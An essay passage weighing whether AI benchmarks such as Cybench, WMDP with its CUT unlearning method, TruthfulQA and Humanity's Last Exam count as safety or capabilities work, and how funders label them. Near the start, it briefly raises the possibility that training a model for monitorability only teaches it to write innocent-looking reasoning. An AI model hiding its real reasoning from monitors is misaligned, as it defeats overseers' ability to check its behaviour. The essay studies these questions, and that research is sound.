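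On the third view, TruthfulQA has little effect because the easiest way to raise the score is to build a better general model, which developers do anyway. Competition on monitorability should improve oversight, unless training for it merely teaches a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. The entry for time horizons reflects the dispute over whether METR's graph prompts more investment than caution.

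### Cybench and the SafeBench prize

Cybench measures how well an AI agent can hack. It has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The leaderboard on Cybench's website gives the share of tasks each model solves, with and without guidance that breaks a task into steps. It also gives the hardest task each model solved, measured by how long the first human team took to solve it.

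The Center for AI Safety confirms in its newsletter that Cybench won one of SafeBench's three first prizes, worth $50,000 each. It says all three winners were chosen because they apply to frontier models, are relevant to current safety challenges and use large datasets. "Large" is an odd description of Cybench's dataset, since it has only 40 tasks. The Center also mentions that the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to evaluate frontier models.

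None of these reasons concerns whether Cybench clearly delineates safety and capabilities, which the call for entries had required. The judges may have considered this and the newsletter left it out. But the published reasons are about whether the results are relevant and whether evaluators use them, which would matter most to someone who holds the first view. Three of the five second prizes also went to tests of what models can do: exploit flaws in web applications, find errors in biological laboratory protocols and recognise facts about their own situation.

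The prize may seem to conflict with the advice that Hendrycks, one of the four judges, had given with Mazeika to keep to clearly defensive cybersecurity projects. If people use the 40 tasks only for measurement, one can reply that measuring an attacker is different from building one. But a program can check a flag automatically, so developers could turn these tasks, and many more from other competitions, into a training environment, as they can with SWE-bench. Cybench's classification is therefore mixed under the third view.

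### WMDP, a measurement published with a method

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measurement, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost over $200,000 to develop. It also introduced a method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), that removes some of the knowledge the questions test.

CUT acts on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It takes the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice at, say, bioterrorism, and subtracts the activations for a prompt that calls it an expert. The difference is a direction that leads away from expertise. CUT then trains the model to minimise

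loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is small if the model's activations on hazardous texts have moved in the novice direction. The retain loss is small if the model's activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia have stayed as they were. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss.

Li and colleagues compared CUT with three earlier unlearning methods on a small model, Zephyr-7B. In the table, dS is the fall in the model's percentage score on WMDP's biology questions, and dC is the change in its MMLU score. The last column applies the trend form of the safety-capabilities test. The slope, b, is negative because more capable models usually know more hazardous biology. Yi-34B, a larger model in the same paper, scores 14.4 points higher than Zephyr on MMLU and 10.8 points higher on the biology questions, so b is about −0.75. Two models give only a rough slope, but that is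 enough for an illustration.

| Method | dS | dC | dS − b × dC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | 36.2 | −1.5 | 35.1 |
| SCRUB | 20.3 | −4.8 | 16.7 |
| SSD | 10.3 | −17.0 | −2.5 |
| LLMU | 6.0 | −13.3 | −4.0 |

CUT passes easily, and it also passes the strict form if a loss of 1.5 points is close enough to zero. SSD and LLMU removed some hazardous knowledge, but they fail because we would expect a model that lost that much general ability to lose even more hazardous knowledge. After CUT, the model's scores fell sharply on virology and computer security, the parts of MMLU closest to the hazardous subjects, but the MMLU average doesn't show this.

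Calculating these values of dS requires the questions, but crediting them with CUT's gain doesn't justify calling the whole paper safety work, because Li and colleagues offered the method only for biology and cybersecurity. They also published chemistry questions, but did not try to remove that knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capabilities. If WMDP counts as safety work because of the accompanying method, the chemistry questions need a different label from the biology questions, even though people can use both in the same way to measure hazardous knowledge.

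The third view gives a better reason for the label, because other researchers have used WMDP for safety. For instance, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses it as the main test of a new unlearning method. The questions could teach an attacker something, so Li and colleagues had experts flag sensitive ones, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions out of the public set. Models did about equally well on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so leaving out the sensitive ones seems to have had little effect on measurement.

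### Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which created Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI. Mazeika and Ren were also on the organising team. So people who had written the safety-capabilities test, and others who had measured benchmarks against it, helped build a benchmark that would probably fail the test under the second view.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they created *Humanity's Last Exam* to inform research and policymaking. MMLU and similar tests had become too easy for that purpose. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the new exam, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author. They tested each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed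 this test, and human reviewers chose from those.

The best score on the text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025, by OpenAI's o3-mini, to 61.4% by September 2026. Phan and colleagues had expected rapid progress and thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The rise doesn't show how much the exam itself contributed to it. Scores started low partly because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer.

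The exam emphasizes mathematics to test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas". That description is close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of general capabilities. The exam would also count as general on the education question in their questionnaire, since its problems typically require graduate-level expertise.

Someone could object that the exam also measures a safety property. It asks models how confident they are in each answer, and Ren and colleagues had found that calibration error on MMLU was nearly independent of accuracy. But the results that Phan and colleagues published for eight models show a different pattern. If we rank the models by accuracy and by calibration, the squared differences add up to 10, so

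ρ = 1 − 6 × 10 / (8 × 63) = 0.88

The likely reason is that all eight models were very confident and nearly always wrong, so getting more answers right easily narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. o3-mini was 10.7 points more accurate than GPT-4o, and its calibration error was 9 points lower. The sample is very small, and two of the eight models answered only the text questions, but these results don't support counting the exam as a safety benchmark under the second view.

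Its organisers could still defend it on the third view. They want to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing risks and governance, and if this led to better policy, the benefit could outweigh a good deal of acceleration. They also kept some questions private to detect models that had merely learned the public ones, and banned questions about weapons of mass destruction.

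The exam's uses in capabilities work are easier to document. *ReThinker* (2026) uses it to test a method for improving scientific reasoning, and *SCOPE* (2025) uses it to test a way of making agents more effective. These researchers could have used another hard test, so the exam's own contribution may be small. Its contribution also depends on what developers gain from working on such questions. According to a participant in a forum discussion, training on questions about quantum physics might make a model smarter in general or only teach it trivia about quantum physics, or the questions might help mainly by showing researchers which of their ideas work. Teaching a model trivia would add little to its general capabilities. The table's "mostly capabilities work" is based on a guess that the other two possibilities happen often enough to outweigh the effect on policy.

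### What funders pay for and researchers claim

The label can affect a benchmark's funding because some funders pay only for safety work. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of agents' capabilities until April 2025, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It required tasks to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, to be difficult enough that models wouldn't soon reach the top of the scale, and to reflect real-world performance. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks, to tests of general ones, such as programming. It gave Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark.

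These criteria resemble the first view, but they favor abilities whose scale people would reverse under the second. They don't require applicants to estimate the effect on capabilities. This omission matters most for AI research, which was first on the funder's list of abilities to test. The funder noted that developers have strong economic incentives to improve their models at it. On the third view, that is a reason to worry about a benchmark of AI research, because developers are likely to use it to guide their work.

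Some of the optional criteria also describe a good training environment. The funder preferred benchmarks that give partial credit instead of a pass or fail, and that give an agent feedback as it works. Partial credit makes a measurement more informative, but it also lets a developer train a model on problems it never fully solves, by rewarding the attempts that got furthest. The funder knew of the general danger, since it separately asked for guidance on avoiding "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", but a proposal could meet every criterion for a new benchmark without addressing it.

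When the funder announced the call on a forum, one reader made a different kind of criticism, arguing that evaluations feed into ineffective governance, that developers' safety frameworks are for show, and that tests like Cybench can't inform decisions. Someone speaking for the call replied that developers were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not determine releases in the long run. They defended Cybench as an imperfect but useful proxy that people already used in governance proposals, though they said future tests would need to be harder. Both sides argued about the value of the information, and neither mentioned that a benchmark might speed up AI, which would be a separate complaint from a critic who holds the third view.

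Researchers have a similar choice when they describe their own work. Cybench's website says it evaluates "cybersecurity capabilities and risks". Stanford's AIMS Lab lists it under "Safety & Security" on its *Cybench* page, and Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* presents it as a safety achievement. A company could just as accurately call a high Cybench score evidence of its agent's skill. TruthfulQA can also be described as a test of either safety or capabilities. Yu and colleagues treat it as a safety benchmark because they define AI safety by its aim of preventing or reducing harm. Under that definition, TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities is irrelevant.

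Researchers can honestly describe the same tasks differently to a safety funder and to a conference on agents. The problem comes when they choose the view after they know which label they want. For example, a team with a new general reasoning test could say in a safety grant application that measurement is harmless, then dismiss a competitor's test because more capable models do better on it. A funder could prevent this by announcing which view it uses before reading the proposals and applying that view to all of them.

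### Three ways to repair the classification

One fix is to classify the release plan instead of the benchmark. The plan would state who gets the tasks, the answers and the results, and whether anyone may train on them. Cybench would then have two rows. A public release would still get a mixed verdict on the third view, while a version that only government institutes could run would count mostly as safety work, because few others could train on it. SafeBench's rules partly did this by requiring authors to publish their code and data by default, but letting the organisers decide case by case for dangerous capabilities.

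An advantage of this repair is that authors control the release plan, at least until somebody leaks the tasks. But secrecy can also hinder other researchers. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests of hazardous knowledge had made it hard for others to study how to remove that knowledge from models. And a plan that covers only the tasks leaves out the effect of published results such as METR's graph.

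A more informative fix is to report each route of influence separately. Humanity's Last Exam would then have three entries on the third view instead of one. The incentives entry would record that developers can compete for a higher score on general academic questions. The attention entry would record that the results may influence both policymakers and investors, though the balance between them is unknown. The information entry would cite researchers who have used the exam to improve reasoning and agents. A reader who thought the exam mainly affected policymakers could see which entry to dispute.

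Authors could add this to a paper's limitations section, but many might not bother. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out, which is much easier to report than how other people might use a benchmark. Funders would probably have to require authors to include this information. Even then, authors would have reasons to describe the benefits in more detail than the harms, so someone else should check the entries.

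The third possibility is to drop the binary label. Three statements would replace "capabilities" or "safety" in TruthfulQA's row: the benchmark tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, more capable models usually do better on it, and it probably has little further effect on what developers do. Most people on either side of the argument about TruthfulQA could accept all three, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about the label.

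A funder who drops the label still has to accept or reject each proposal, but can do so by comparing the benchmark's expected benefit with its expected harm and cost. The funder might pay for a test of hacking that also helps developers a little, and reject a test of truthfulness that does no harm but produces no new information. This comparison takes more work than checking a label, so it may not be worthwhile for a small grant, though it probably is for a grant of several million dollars.
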